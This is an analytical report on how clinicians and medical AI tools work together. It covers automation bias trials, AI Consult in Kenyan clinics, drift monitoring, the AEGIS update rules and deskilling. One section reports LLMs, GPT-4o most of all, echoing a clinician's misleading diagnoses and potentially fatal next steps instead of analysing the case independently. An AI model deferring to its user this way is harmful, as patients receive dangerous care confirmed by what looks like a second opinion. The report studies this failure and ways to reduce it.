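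Results from other experiments seem to differ widely on how much damage wrong advice does. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. Inexperienced radiologists gave correct ratings 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong, compared with 82% and 46% for very experienced radiologists.

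Studies of pathologists report much smaller effects. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports automation bias "in its purest form" at a rate of about 7%. It found that time pressure seemed to make the bias more severe but did not make it more frequent, although there were few cases. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a trial by the model's developers, the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings. Twelve readings (0.2% of the total) met a strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer.

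Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counts, because accurate figures from the same data can support either a vendor or a critic. In Chanda and colleagues' data, physicians left 66% of CORA's errors uncorrected. They gave up a right answer in 35% of the cases where CORA was wrong and they had been right, but such cases made up only 2.3% of all decisions.

The AI's error rate explains much of the rest. Qazi and colleagues made half of the recommendations wrong, and Dratsch and colleagues made 12 of 40 wrong. Such trials are good for measuring how often doctors catch errors, but they exaggerate how often a doctor with a decent tool would face one. The lung pathology model was wrong about one time in 44, so there was little bad advice to adopt.

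Doctors may also rely on AI less in real clinics than in experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial in which an algorithm could not reliably distinguish notes by doctors who had a chatbot's help from notes by doctors who did not. The two groups' diagnoses, test orders and treatment plans also did not differ significantly. These results are evidence against wholesale copying. But the same would be true if doctors had ignored the chatbot, so the trial provides little evidence about whether they would have caught its errors.

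### Training, explanations and warnings

The usual remedy for automation bias is to train clinicians. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, doctors still showed automation bias after 20 hours of training. The trial could not show whether the training helped, because both groups had taken the course. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites work suggesting that doctors benefit more from an LLM when they have had such training. Both findings could be true if training mainly teaches doctors to get more out of good advice. To test this, researchers would have to train half of the doctors and then give all of them a mixture of good and bad advice.

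Explanations of AI advice have had mixed results. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

An LLM's citations are a kind of explanation that a doctor can check. Chanda and colleagues asked physicians to judge whether each source supported CORA's answer, regardless of whether they thought the answer was right. CORA was right on 93% of the questions where most of the physicians found at least one supporting source, and on 66% of the others.

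But a source that seemed to support a wrong answer went together with a much lower catch rate:

| Situation | No supporting source | At least one supporting source |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong at first: physician adopted CORA's answer | 34% (17 of 50) | 77% (93 of 121) |
| CORA wrong, physician right at first: physician kept her own answer | 92% (23 of 25) | 35% (8 of 23) |

The numbers in the bottom row are small, and the researchers did not assign supporting sources at random, so the wrong answers that seem to have support may also be more plausible ones that physicians would have found harder to reject even without a citation. Still, a careful user of a grounded tool is supposed to check the source.

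In one trial, a warning about the particular answer did better. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, randomized 72 AI-trained physicians to see ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations with or without a nudge. As before, three of the six recommendations contained planted errors. The nudge stated ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks and gave each recommendation a traffic-light color and a numerical rating, which was averaged from three LLMs of different families. Physicians who saw the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

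The general accuracy figure is unlikely to explain most of this effect, since participants in the heart-sound experiment also knew the AI's supposed accuracy and kept following its advice. The rating of each case probably mattered more, but the trial tested the two together. The rating also comes from LLM judges, which approve some serious errors. A green light on a wrong answer might reassure a doctor just as a seemingly supportive citation would. Testing this would require separate results for the errors that the judges missed.

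### Who should answer first

Another remedy is to have the clinician commit to an answer before she sees the AI's. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which means designing a tool so that people must think before accepting its advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) helped popularize the idea in AI research, arguing that it can reduce overreliance on AI.

Schlicker and colleagues had half of their participants classify each heart sound recording before seeing the AI's recommendation, and these participants did no better overall than those who saw the recommendation first. In the last block, where the AI was always wrong, they averaged 52% correct, compared with 65% for the other group. The researchers had predicted the opposite. This is weak evidence that judging first does harm, because the difference is not statistically significant in a simple comparison of the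 two averages (t ≈ 1.75).

Judging first didn't protect the participants, perhaps because they lost confidence in their own answers. As the AI got worse, their confidence in their first answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI, although those answers were as accurate as ever. They seem to have taken each disagreement as a sign that they had misheard. Schlicker and colleagues call this interpretation tentative.

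The physicians in the CORA study also recorded their own answers first, yet they still abandoned about a third of their correct answers when CORA was wrong. The study had no group that saw CORA's answer first, so it can't show whether recording an answer first made physicians less likely to follow CORA's mistakes.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared giving physicians an AI's analysis before and after they made their own diagnosis. Seventy US physicians worked through up to six written cases in an hour, using a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to collaborate. One group read the AI's analysis first. The other answered using conventional resources such as UpToDate or Google, then pasted their answers into the AI and could revise them. The AI also compared its analysis with the physician's, showing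 where they agreed and criticizing each diagnosis.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| AI after the physician | 82% |
| AI before the physician | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The difference between the two orders was not statistically significant, but the trial was too small to reliably detect a difference of less than about 10 points. Physicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the part of the score that would affect a patient most directly.

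The 75% comes from the first answers of the group that consulted the AI afterwards. Their rise to 82% therefore includes any gain from looking at the case again. They improved their diagnosis or next steps in 52 cases and made them worse in 12.

Everett and colleagues planted no errors in the AI's advice, and their AI outperformed the unaided physicians. Under those conditions, following the AI more closely will tend to raise doctors' scores, which might explain why seeing the AI first looked better for final diagnoses. But it does not explain the heart-sound result, where the group that saw the AI's answer first also did better when following it was always a mistake. Neither trial supports a rule that doctors should always answer first, and no experiment here varied both the order and the AI's error rate in realistic clinical work.

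A recorded first answer is still useful for measurement. Without it, Chanda and colleagues could have reported that accuracy rose but not how many right answers the physicians gave up. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that answering first might also help doctors keep their diagnostic skills, though it would take some extra time.

### Whether the pair beats either one alone

*AI Consilium* cites an analysis by Wang and colleagues, who found that clinicians using an LLM did better on average than unaided clinicians on several kinds of diagnostic task. The size of the benefit varied with the model, the study design and the type of case. Wang and colleagues also found a substantial risk of bias, including publication bias, which arises when studies with disappointing results stay unpublished, so the true average benefit may be smaller.

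It is much less common for a doctor and an AI together to beat the AI alone. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, described in Medical Economics, concluded that physician-AI teams did not outperform AI alone or the better of the two partners. One likely reason is algorithm aversion, the tendency to override an algorithm's advice even after learning that it is more accurate. According to Medical Economics, about 75% of studies on the subject find this tendency, and it is strongest among highly trained experts. The same doctors can also trust a tool too much when it is wrong.

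An influential 2024 trial illustrates the second problem. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that 50 physicians in the trial diagnosed written cases with or without access to an LLM. Those with access scored 76% and the others 74%, a difference that was not significant. The LLM alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

Everett and colleagues used the same cases and scoring as the earlier trial, and attribute their better result to adapting the LLM for collaboration. That may be right, but their physicians also had more experience with generative AI. Only 8% had never used it, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

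Whether AI advice makes a doctor more accurate depends on how often each is right when the other is wrong, and on how often the doctor switches to the AI's answer in those cases. In the CORA study, physicians adopted the AI's answer in 64% of cases where only the AI was right, and gave up their own in 35% of cases where only they were right. At those rates, the advice improves accuracy as long as there are fewer than about 1.8 cases that only the doctor gets right for each case that only the AI gets right. The ratio in CORA was well below that, at about 0.28, because only the doctor was right in 48 cases and only the AI in 171. A hospital could estimate both counts for its own tool with an audit in which clinicians and the model answer separately.

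This also explains why deferring to AI can help with one tool and hurt with another. Once the heart-sound AI was right on only 60% of recordings, people did worse with it than without it. Doctors who defer to a tool benefit while it works, but most of those in the experiment did not notice when it stopped working.

### When the AI checks the clinician

At Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, clinicians examine patients and write notes, and a tool called AI Consult checks the notes for mistakes. A clinician named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that without the tool she would have sent home a child who turned out to need a specialist. The specialist confirmed the diagnosis, and the child may need surgery.

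Clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year supervised internship, provide most primary care in Kenya. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that checks their notes as they work. Whenever an officer moves on from an important field in the patient's record, such as the diagnosis or the medications, the software sends the notes so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model returns a color, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concerns. Yellow appears as a bell that the officer may open or ignore. Red opens a message that she must read and acknowledge before continuing, although she may still keep her plan.

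Penda reached this design by trial and error. Officers had to click a button to use an earlier version, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. They often failed to act on its feedback even when it was correct. Penda then considered running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the officer had usually explained the plan and was uncomfortable taking it back. Penda also had to adjust the number of alerts, because officers began to ignore the warnings when the threshold for red was too low.

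Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics to clinicians with and without AI Consult. Independent physicians rated the records and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. That is one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. These figures imply that, without the tool, the raters found a diagnostic error in about a third of visits and a treatment error in more than half, so there were many errors for a second check to catch.

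Of the 18 authors, seven work at OpenAI, which supplied the model, and ten work at Penda, which developed the tool. The independent raters guard against some of the bias this could introduce, but they saw only the written records. AI Consult prompts officers to write fuller notes, which can look like better care. Better documentation would have the most effect on history-taking errors, which showed the largest improvement, a 32% drop.

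In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, but the difference was not statistically significant.

In a later trial at Penda, Agweyu and colleagues directly measured how patients fared, enrolling 9,691 of them at 16 clinics (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, *Nature Medicine*, June 2026). They randomized 103 clinical officers, 52 to AI Consult and 51 to the same record system with the tool switched off, according to ReachMD. The main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days as judged by experts, occurred in 2.2% of patients with AI support and 2.0% without, a difference that was not statistically significant.

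University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that the trial found the tool safe and confirmed that it improved the quality of notes and decisions. Only about 200 of the patients had a treatment failure in either group, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. Epocrates reports that detecting one in such a setting would take more than 100,000 patients. The claim that AI Consult makes patients healthier remains unproven until someone runs a trial of that size.

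The reversed arrangement has one clear advantage over asking an AI for advice. If AI Consult misses an error, the patient gets the same care she would have received without it. The tool can do harm only when an officer abandons a sound plan because of its warning. Korom and colleagues found no patient safety report in which its advice had actively caused harm, but such reports include only harm that somebody noticed.

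### When the clinician steers the AI

In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI was told to analyze the case independently, but when it answered second, it tended to copy the physician's next steps as well as the diagnoses. It included all of the physician's next steps in 52% of sampled cases, compared with 24% when it answered first.

*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect across 21 configurations of eight models, using 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each model first analyzed a case alone, then received it again with a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and next steps and an instruction to do its own analysis.

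When the clinician gave an expert list that included the right diagnosis, the models named it 20.4 percentage points more often. Some of this gain probably came from simply copying the list. When the list left out the right diagnosis, the models named it 5.4 points less often on average. GPT-4o, the model behind AI Consult, did worst, with a drop of 29.8 points. Some configurations of newer models that used more computation for reasoning barely changed.

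The misleading lists also contained next steps that an inexperienced clinician might suggest but that could hurt the patient. Expert clinicians had graded each step by the worst harm it could do. The table shows the share of these steps that three of the configurations repeated.

| Potential harm | GPT-4o | GPT-5, high reasoning | Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 89.8% | 59.3% | 39.0% |
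| Moderate | 87.9% | 48.5% | 34.3% |
| Severe | 90.2% | 37.7% | 31.1% |
| Death | 77.8% | 25.9% | 11.1% |

If the AI makes the same mistake as a doctor, she will probably take its answer as independent confirmation and have less reason to recheck her judgment than if she had never asked.

Lopez and colleagues did not test AI Consult, and their results may not carry over to it. AI Consult prompts GPT-4o to find faults in a plan, whereas Lopez and colleagues requested a new list of diagnoses and next steps. Their misleading clinician was also fictional and designed to be wrong. But clinical officers at Penda do make errors, and the model processes their notes before raising any alert, so the same tendency could make it miss some of those errors.

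In the simulations, running the model 20 times and keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs cut the average share of potentially fatal suggestions that the models repeated from 32.1% to 5.3%. Telling the model that the clinician was unsure also recovered accuracy lost to misleading input, while keeping the benefit of expert input.

A doctor can apply the second idea without new software. If she types that she plans to give the usual dose of enoxaparin and asks whether that is right, she invites agreement. She could instead write her dose on paper, give the tool only the patient's weight, kidney results and reason for treatment, and then compare the two.

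## Keeping content, system and reviewers sound after launch

A hospital that tested its dosing tool in January cannot assume the results still hold in December. New trials may have changed the recommended dose. The vendor may have replaced the model, or the hospital may be treating different patients. The pharmacists who check the answers may also have become worse at it, because they get less practice working out doses themselves.

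### One new trial, from journal to answer

Suppose a new trial finds that patients with severe kidney disease do better on a lower dose of enoxaparin than UpToDate recommends. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Clinical intelligence for the AI era requires both expert and machine* (2026), UpToDate's clinical experts would weigh the trial against the wider evidence and grade the strength of the recommendation. The company would then revise the article, have peers review it for consensus and publish it.

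The experts may decide to change nothing, for example because the trial was small or the drug's maker paid for it. Software that searches the medical literature directly could cite the trial sooner, but no expert would have weighed it first.

The company's account gives no typical time between a trial's publication and the revised article. During that time, the tool faithfully repeats the old dose and passes any test that compares its answers with the article. The number of patients affected depends on how often doctors ask:

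outdated answers = affected answers per day × days until the revision

If doctors ask about this dose 20 times a day and the revision takes 45 days, they receive 900 outdated answers. A publisher could reduce that number by having the tool decline the question or show a notice while the experts decide. A hospital could measure the delay by picking a few important trials each year and recording when each appeared and when the tool's answer changed.

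Revising the article may not change the answer. A second article, on kidney disease, might still give the old dose, and the tool might retrieve that passage instead. The model may also reproduce the old dose from its training data. And if nobody updates the rubric, a grader will mark the new, correct answer as wrong. An editor therefore has to find every passage and criterion that mentions the dose, then ask the tool the question again. Wolters Kluwer says its experts continuously evaluate the tool's clinical performance, but it does not mention retesting the tool whenever an article changes.

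### Rerunning old tests on a new version

When developers change the model or the software around it, they can repeat earlier tests to see whether anything has broken, which is called regression testing. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes this practice for Hyperscribe, an AI agent built into an electronic health record. Clinicians' feedback, technical problems or costs may prompt a change, but the developers must test each changed version against their full set of rubrics before releasing it.

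The average score is not enough to judge a new version. Suppose the old version of the dosing tool passes 950 of 1,000 test questions and the new one passes 965. The new version may have fixed 25 answers and broken 10 that used to be right. If two of those 10 now recommend overdoses, the hospital may prefer the old version. An expert could read the 35 answers that changed between pass and fail in a couple of hours, which makes this one of the least time-consuming forms of expert review. Some of the changes will be due to chance, since a language model can answer the same question differently each time, so the developers should run each version several times.

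Test questions also differ from a hospital's own cases. The imaging platform in *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) therefore validates each model in silent mode, running it on real cases without showing clinicians the results. Once the model is live, a clinician who rates an output negatively gets a fixed questionnaire about the reason. Developers can count these answers instead of reading free-text comments one by one.

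### Noticing that patients or practice have changed

A model can become less accurate even if nobody changes it. Health data change over time for reasons such as shifts in a population's age or diet and new technology that measures more accurately (Rotalinti, 2026). Covariate drift is a change in the model's inputs, for instance when a hospital opens a dialysis unit and sees more patients with kidney disease. In concept drift, the same inputs come to predict different outcomes, as when a new treatment makes a once-dangerous test result less dangerous.

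Software can detect covariate drift without needing the correct answers, by comparing this month's kidney results with last year's. To detect concept drift, a hospital needs to know how patients fared or what an expert would have concluded, and this information arrives late or takes clinicians' time to produce.

Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* describes a way to monitor a model that looks for bleeding in the brain. Five other models read the same scan, and the software measures how closely they agree with the main one. Disagreement is a reason for a radiologist to examine the scan more closely, but agreement is weaker evidence that the main model is working properly, because a new scanner might confuse all six models in the same way.

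Experts therefore still have to read a sample of real answers. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026), which draws on 350,000 coaching conversations between patients and an AI, warns that occasional, unplanned review by clinicians is likely to miss important failures. It advises therapists to ask how the company selects conversations for review and what happens when a reviewer finds a problem. If the company acts on the findings, the system's decision thresholds and replies should change over time, and automated and human ratings should agree more often. But agreement also rises if reviewers see the automated rating first and start to go along with it.

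Hospitals have little research to help them choose among these methods. Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, found that the evidence on specific monitoring methods was sparse and varied.

### How AEGIS decides on an update

Researchers at the Karolinska Institutet in Sweden have turned these checks into explicit rules in a system called AEGIS. *npj Digital Medicine* published it on 13 October 2026, according to the Greek news site Newsbeast. *AEGIS*, a March preprint by Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), sets out the rules and tests in detail. They point out that the FDA's database of adverse events misses a gradual loss of accuracy, because such a loss is not an event that anyone can report.

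AEGIS divides patient cases into three sets. Developers train each version of a model on the training set. They never train on the "golden" set, which stays fixed so that they can test every version on the same cases. The third set is the latest batch of new cases, which developers use to check for drift and then add to the training set.

The software considers four decisions about a new version, in the order shown, and makes the first one that applies.

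| Decision | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Reject | The version scores below a safety floor on the golden set |
| Clinical review | It scores only just above the floor, or clearly worse than the first approved version |
| Conditional approval | The new cases show moderate drift, or there is a concern about fairness or explainability |
| Approve | None of the above |

Clinical review requires people to validate the version before release. Under conditional approval, the developer can release it but must monitor it more closely.

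A separate alarm goes off if the version already in use performs badly on the newest cases or if those cases differ drastically from earlier ones. If a hospital receives an approval and an alarm together, the new version has passed but the one in use may be failing. A rejection with an alarm is the most serious combination, because the version in use may be unsafe and there is nothing better to replace it.

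### What the tests of AEGIS found

Afdideh and colleagues first tried the rules on a model that detects sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in the records of 20,336 intensive-care patients. The golden set held 4,067 of these patients. They trained 11 versions of the model, numbered 0 to 10, and deliberately distorted some of the later data to see how the software would respond. The safety floor was a sensitivity of 65%.

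| Version | Newest data | Sensitivity | Decision | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Ordinary cases from one hospital | 72.3–75.3% | Approve | No |
| 6 | Half from a second hospital | 80.9% | Conditional approval | No |
| 7 | Ordinary cases again | 70.2% | Clinical review | No |
| 8 | 100 cases with extreme distortions | 69.7% | Approve | Yes |
| 9 | Ordinary cases | 82.4% | Approve | No |
| 10 | 25,000 cases with false labels and values | 42.8% | Reject | Yes |

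The researchers conclude that AEGIS made the correct decision under controlled conditions, but the approval of version 8 contradicts their own rules. They limited the decline from the first approved version to 1.5 percentage points. Version 7 was 2.1 points below the first version and went to clinical review. Version 8 was 2.6 points below, so it should have gone to review too. If about 9% of the golden patients had sepsis, as in the first training set, version 8 missed roughly nine more cases than the first version.

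The drift thresholds also leave a gap. AEGIS monitors 34 measurements and calculates the share whose distribution has changed significantly. A share between 30% and 70% counts as minor drift and leads to conditional approval, while a share above 90% counts as major drift and sets off the alarm, so a share of 80% triggers neither response. Medical experts may not notice this kind of error in a set of rules, so someone should test the software with cases just on either side of each threshold.

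In this simulation, AEGIS also added every batch to the training set, regardless of its decision about the model. After version 10, the corrupted batch made up more than half of the training cases, so the next version would have learned from it too. The design requires new cases to pass quality control and have reliable labels, some of them settled by experts, before they join the training set, but the simulation evidently did not include this safeguard.

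The second test used a model that outlines brain tumors on MRI scans. The score, from 0 to 1, measured how much the model's outlines overlapped with outlines that experts had validated. The researchers switched off clinical review and conditional approval, reasoning that a version is either good enough for planning treatment or not.

The researchers first trained the model on scans taken after treatment, and the golden set contained only such scans. Later they added scans taken before surgery. The model's score on the golden set peaked at 0.742, then fell to between 0.698 and 0.723 for the last five versions. AEGIS rejected all five because they scored below the last approved version, although each was above the safety floor of 0.676. Meanwhile, scores on the incoming pre-surgery scans had risen to 0.90 or higher.

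Whether these rejections were right depends on the hospital's patients. A hospital that mainly follows people after treatment should keep the older version, but one that mainly plans first operations might be better off with a rejected version. The software can't account for this difference because it uses the golden set as the standard. A clinician could, but the researchers had turned off the decision that would have referred the question to one.

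Afdideh and colleagues describe both tests as a proof of concept and the thresholds as illustrative. They did not measure how much work AEGIS would create for human overseers, or how often clinicians would correctly judge the versions sent to them for review.

### Who can stop an update

AEGIS only advises, and according to Newsbeast, the manufacturer and the regulatory process still decide whether a new version goes into use. In the United States, a manufacturer can ask the FDA to approve a plan for future changes in advance. Once the plan is approved, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each one, so the FDA may not examine a particular update before it reaches a hospital. The FDA is also considering how to monitor devices that use generative AI once they are on the market. According to TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical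 benefits*, the agency asked for comments on a discussion paper by 19 October 2026.

Amoei and colleagues want named people in a hospital to have the power to pause a tool and the duty to order a new audit if a safety problem arises. The researchers would also treat a rising double-fault rate as a warning that clinicians and the model no longer make up for each other's errors. *Healthcare AI Governance Needs Post-Launch Control* likewise recommends a named owner for each tool, so that clinicians who notice something odd know who will receive their report.

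These powers are limited if the vendor runs the model on its own computers. The hospital may be able to stop using the tool but not to keep an earlier version, and it may not know when the model has changed. The framework in Becker's Hospital Review's *AI liability* would make developers accountable for disclosing updates and require hospitals to revalidate a tool after any material update. A hospital could write both requirements into its contract, along with a period to test the new version while the old one stays available.

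The number of tools may be a bigger obstacle. In TechTarget's *As AI tools multiply, health systems are centralizing AI management*, Inova Health in Virginia reports about 70 AI features in use and 12 or more new ones every month. At that rate, the total would double in about six months. Mount Sinai in New York has more than 100 uses of AI. Its assurance lab tests higher-risk tools before launch and monitors them afterwards, but this takes so much labor that Mount Sinai is trying a commercial platform to speed it up. Neither health system could have experts re-examine everything after each update, so both need to decide in advance which updates count as material.

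### Twelve deployments with no reported oversight

*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved doctors during development and testing, but none of the studies reported a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight after launch. The reviewers proposed a six-point checklist covering design through maintenance.

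Yesil, a physician who founded a health AI company, concludes that human oversight "vanishes the moment the software goes live." The finding does not support this, because researchers often write up a deployment soon after launch and focus on accuracy, and another department may handle the monitoring. A study of one of Mount Sinai's tools, for example, could easily leave out the assurance lab.

Twelve studies are also too few to support a claim about hospitals in general. None of the twelve described formal oversight, but even if they were a random sample of deployment studies, up to about a quarter of all such studies could still describe it (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval).

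The finding does show that these 12 studies offer hospitals no example of continuing oversight to copy, and no evidence that such oversight worked. *Advances in Closed-Loop Artificial Intelligence for Healthcare* (2026) searched more broadly for studies in which clinicians give feedback to systems already in use, and only 15 of 3,466 records met its criteria. Most of the work it describes either retrains the model on clinicians' corrections or simply lets clinicians override an output.

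To find out how common continuing oversight is, researchers would have to ask hospitals for their monitoring records instead of relying on published papers. The absence of records at a hospital would be much stronger evidence that oversight is missing than the absence of any mention of it in a paper.

### Whether clinicians lose their skill

Reviewers can only catch errors they can recognize, so a hospital also has to worry about deskilling, the loss of ability through lack of practice. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI software marks possible growths on the screen while the doctor examines the bowel. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that had introduced such software. They compared only examinations done without AI,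 from the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after.

The share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the software caused the drop, doctors missed adenomas in about one more patient in every 17 they examined without the software's help.

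The study was observational, so other changes could explain the result. The patients examined without AI after its introduction may have been less likely to have adenomas, although the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The doctors were also busier in the second period, when they performed 1,382 colonoscopies, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. Tired or hurried doctors find fewer growths.

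Another reason for doubt is that doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations with AI, a lower rate than they had achieved without help before the software arrived. Deskilling alone would not easily explain this unless the software was of little use, so the patients or the working conditions had probably changed as well. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have paid less attention when the software was off because they had become used to its help, in which case a reminder might solve the problem.

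A stronger study would randomly assign some doctors to use AI for several months, then test all of them without it on comparable patients. It should also test the specific skill needed for review. A doctor who finds fewer growths by herself will not necessarily become worse at rejecting a false alarm, and spotting a wrong dose, as a pharmacist must, is another skill still. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of reviews, lists measuring deskilling and over-reliance among the open questions for future studies.

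A hospital can act to protect its reviewers before that research is done. It could have each pharmacist work out a few doses a week without the tool and compare her answers with an expert's. This would give her practice and let the hospital measure her accuracy without the tool.

### What a maintenance record should show

A maintenance record should let an outsider reconstruct what the tool told a doctor on a given day and why it later changed. For each answer, the record should include the question, the response with its sources, the time, the tool's version and what the clinician did with the response. For each update, AEGIS also records the test scores, the thresholds in force, the data used and the reason for the decision. Without the thresholds, nobody outside the project could have noticed that version 8 should have gone to clinical review.

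Detailed usage logs help when something goes wrong. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) describes Scout, a tool at Duke for searching patient records. Staff ran 752 reusable tasks a total of 15,322 times, and the software logged every response with its citations and any feedback. When a defect appeared, the team could identify which users it might have affected. The team could also reassess old tasks after changing the model.

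For the enoxaparin trial, the entries might look like this:

| Date | Reviewer | What she reviewed | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Kidney specialist | The new trial and earlier evidence | Recommended the lower dose |
| 16 March | Two peer reviewers | The revised article | Approved it and removed the old dose from a second article |
| 17 March | Physician editor | Rubrics that mention the dose | Corrected four criteria |
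| 18 March | Hospital pharmacist | 40 test answers | Found two with the old dose and paused the topic |
| 20 March | Hospital pharmacist | The same 40 questions, after a fix | Reopened the topic |

The entry for 18 March is the most informative because it shows a reviewer who had the power to stop the tool and did so.

The hospital should also record the catch rate over time, which takes more data than it might expect. Suppose it plants 50 errors in the review queue in spring and another 50 in autumn, and the pharmacists catch 30 the first time and 25 the second. The catch rate fell from 60% to 50%, but the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of about 29 points to a rise of about 9. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall of this size, the hospital would need about 390 planted errors in each period. At four minutes each, reviewing them takes 26 hours per period,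 which is manageable for a team but too much to repeat for each pharmacist. The errors also have to be equally hard to catch in both periods, or the hospital will mistake an easier test for better reviewers.

If the catch rate falls, the pharmacists' unaided answers can help explain why. If they still work out doses correctly without the tool, they have probably become less vigilant or have less time, and the hospital should look at their workload. If their unaided answers have also got worse, they need practice before the hospital relies on their review of those doses.
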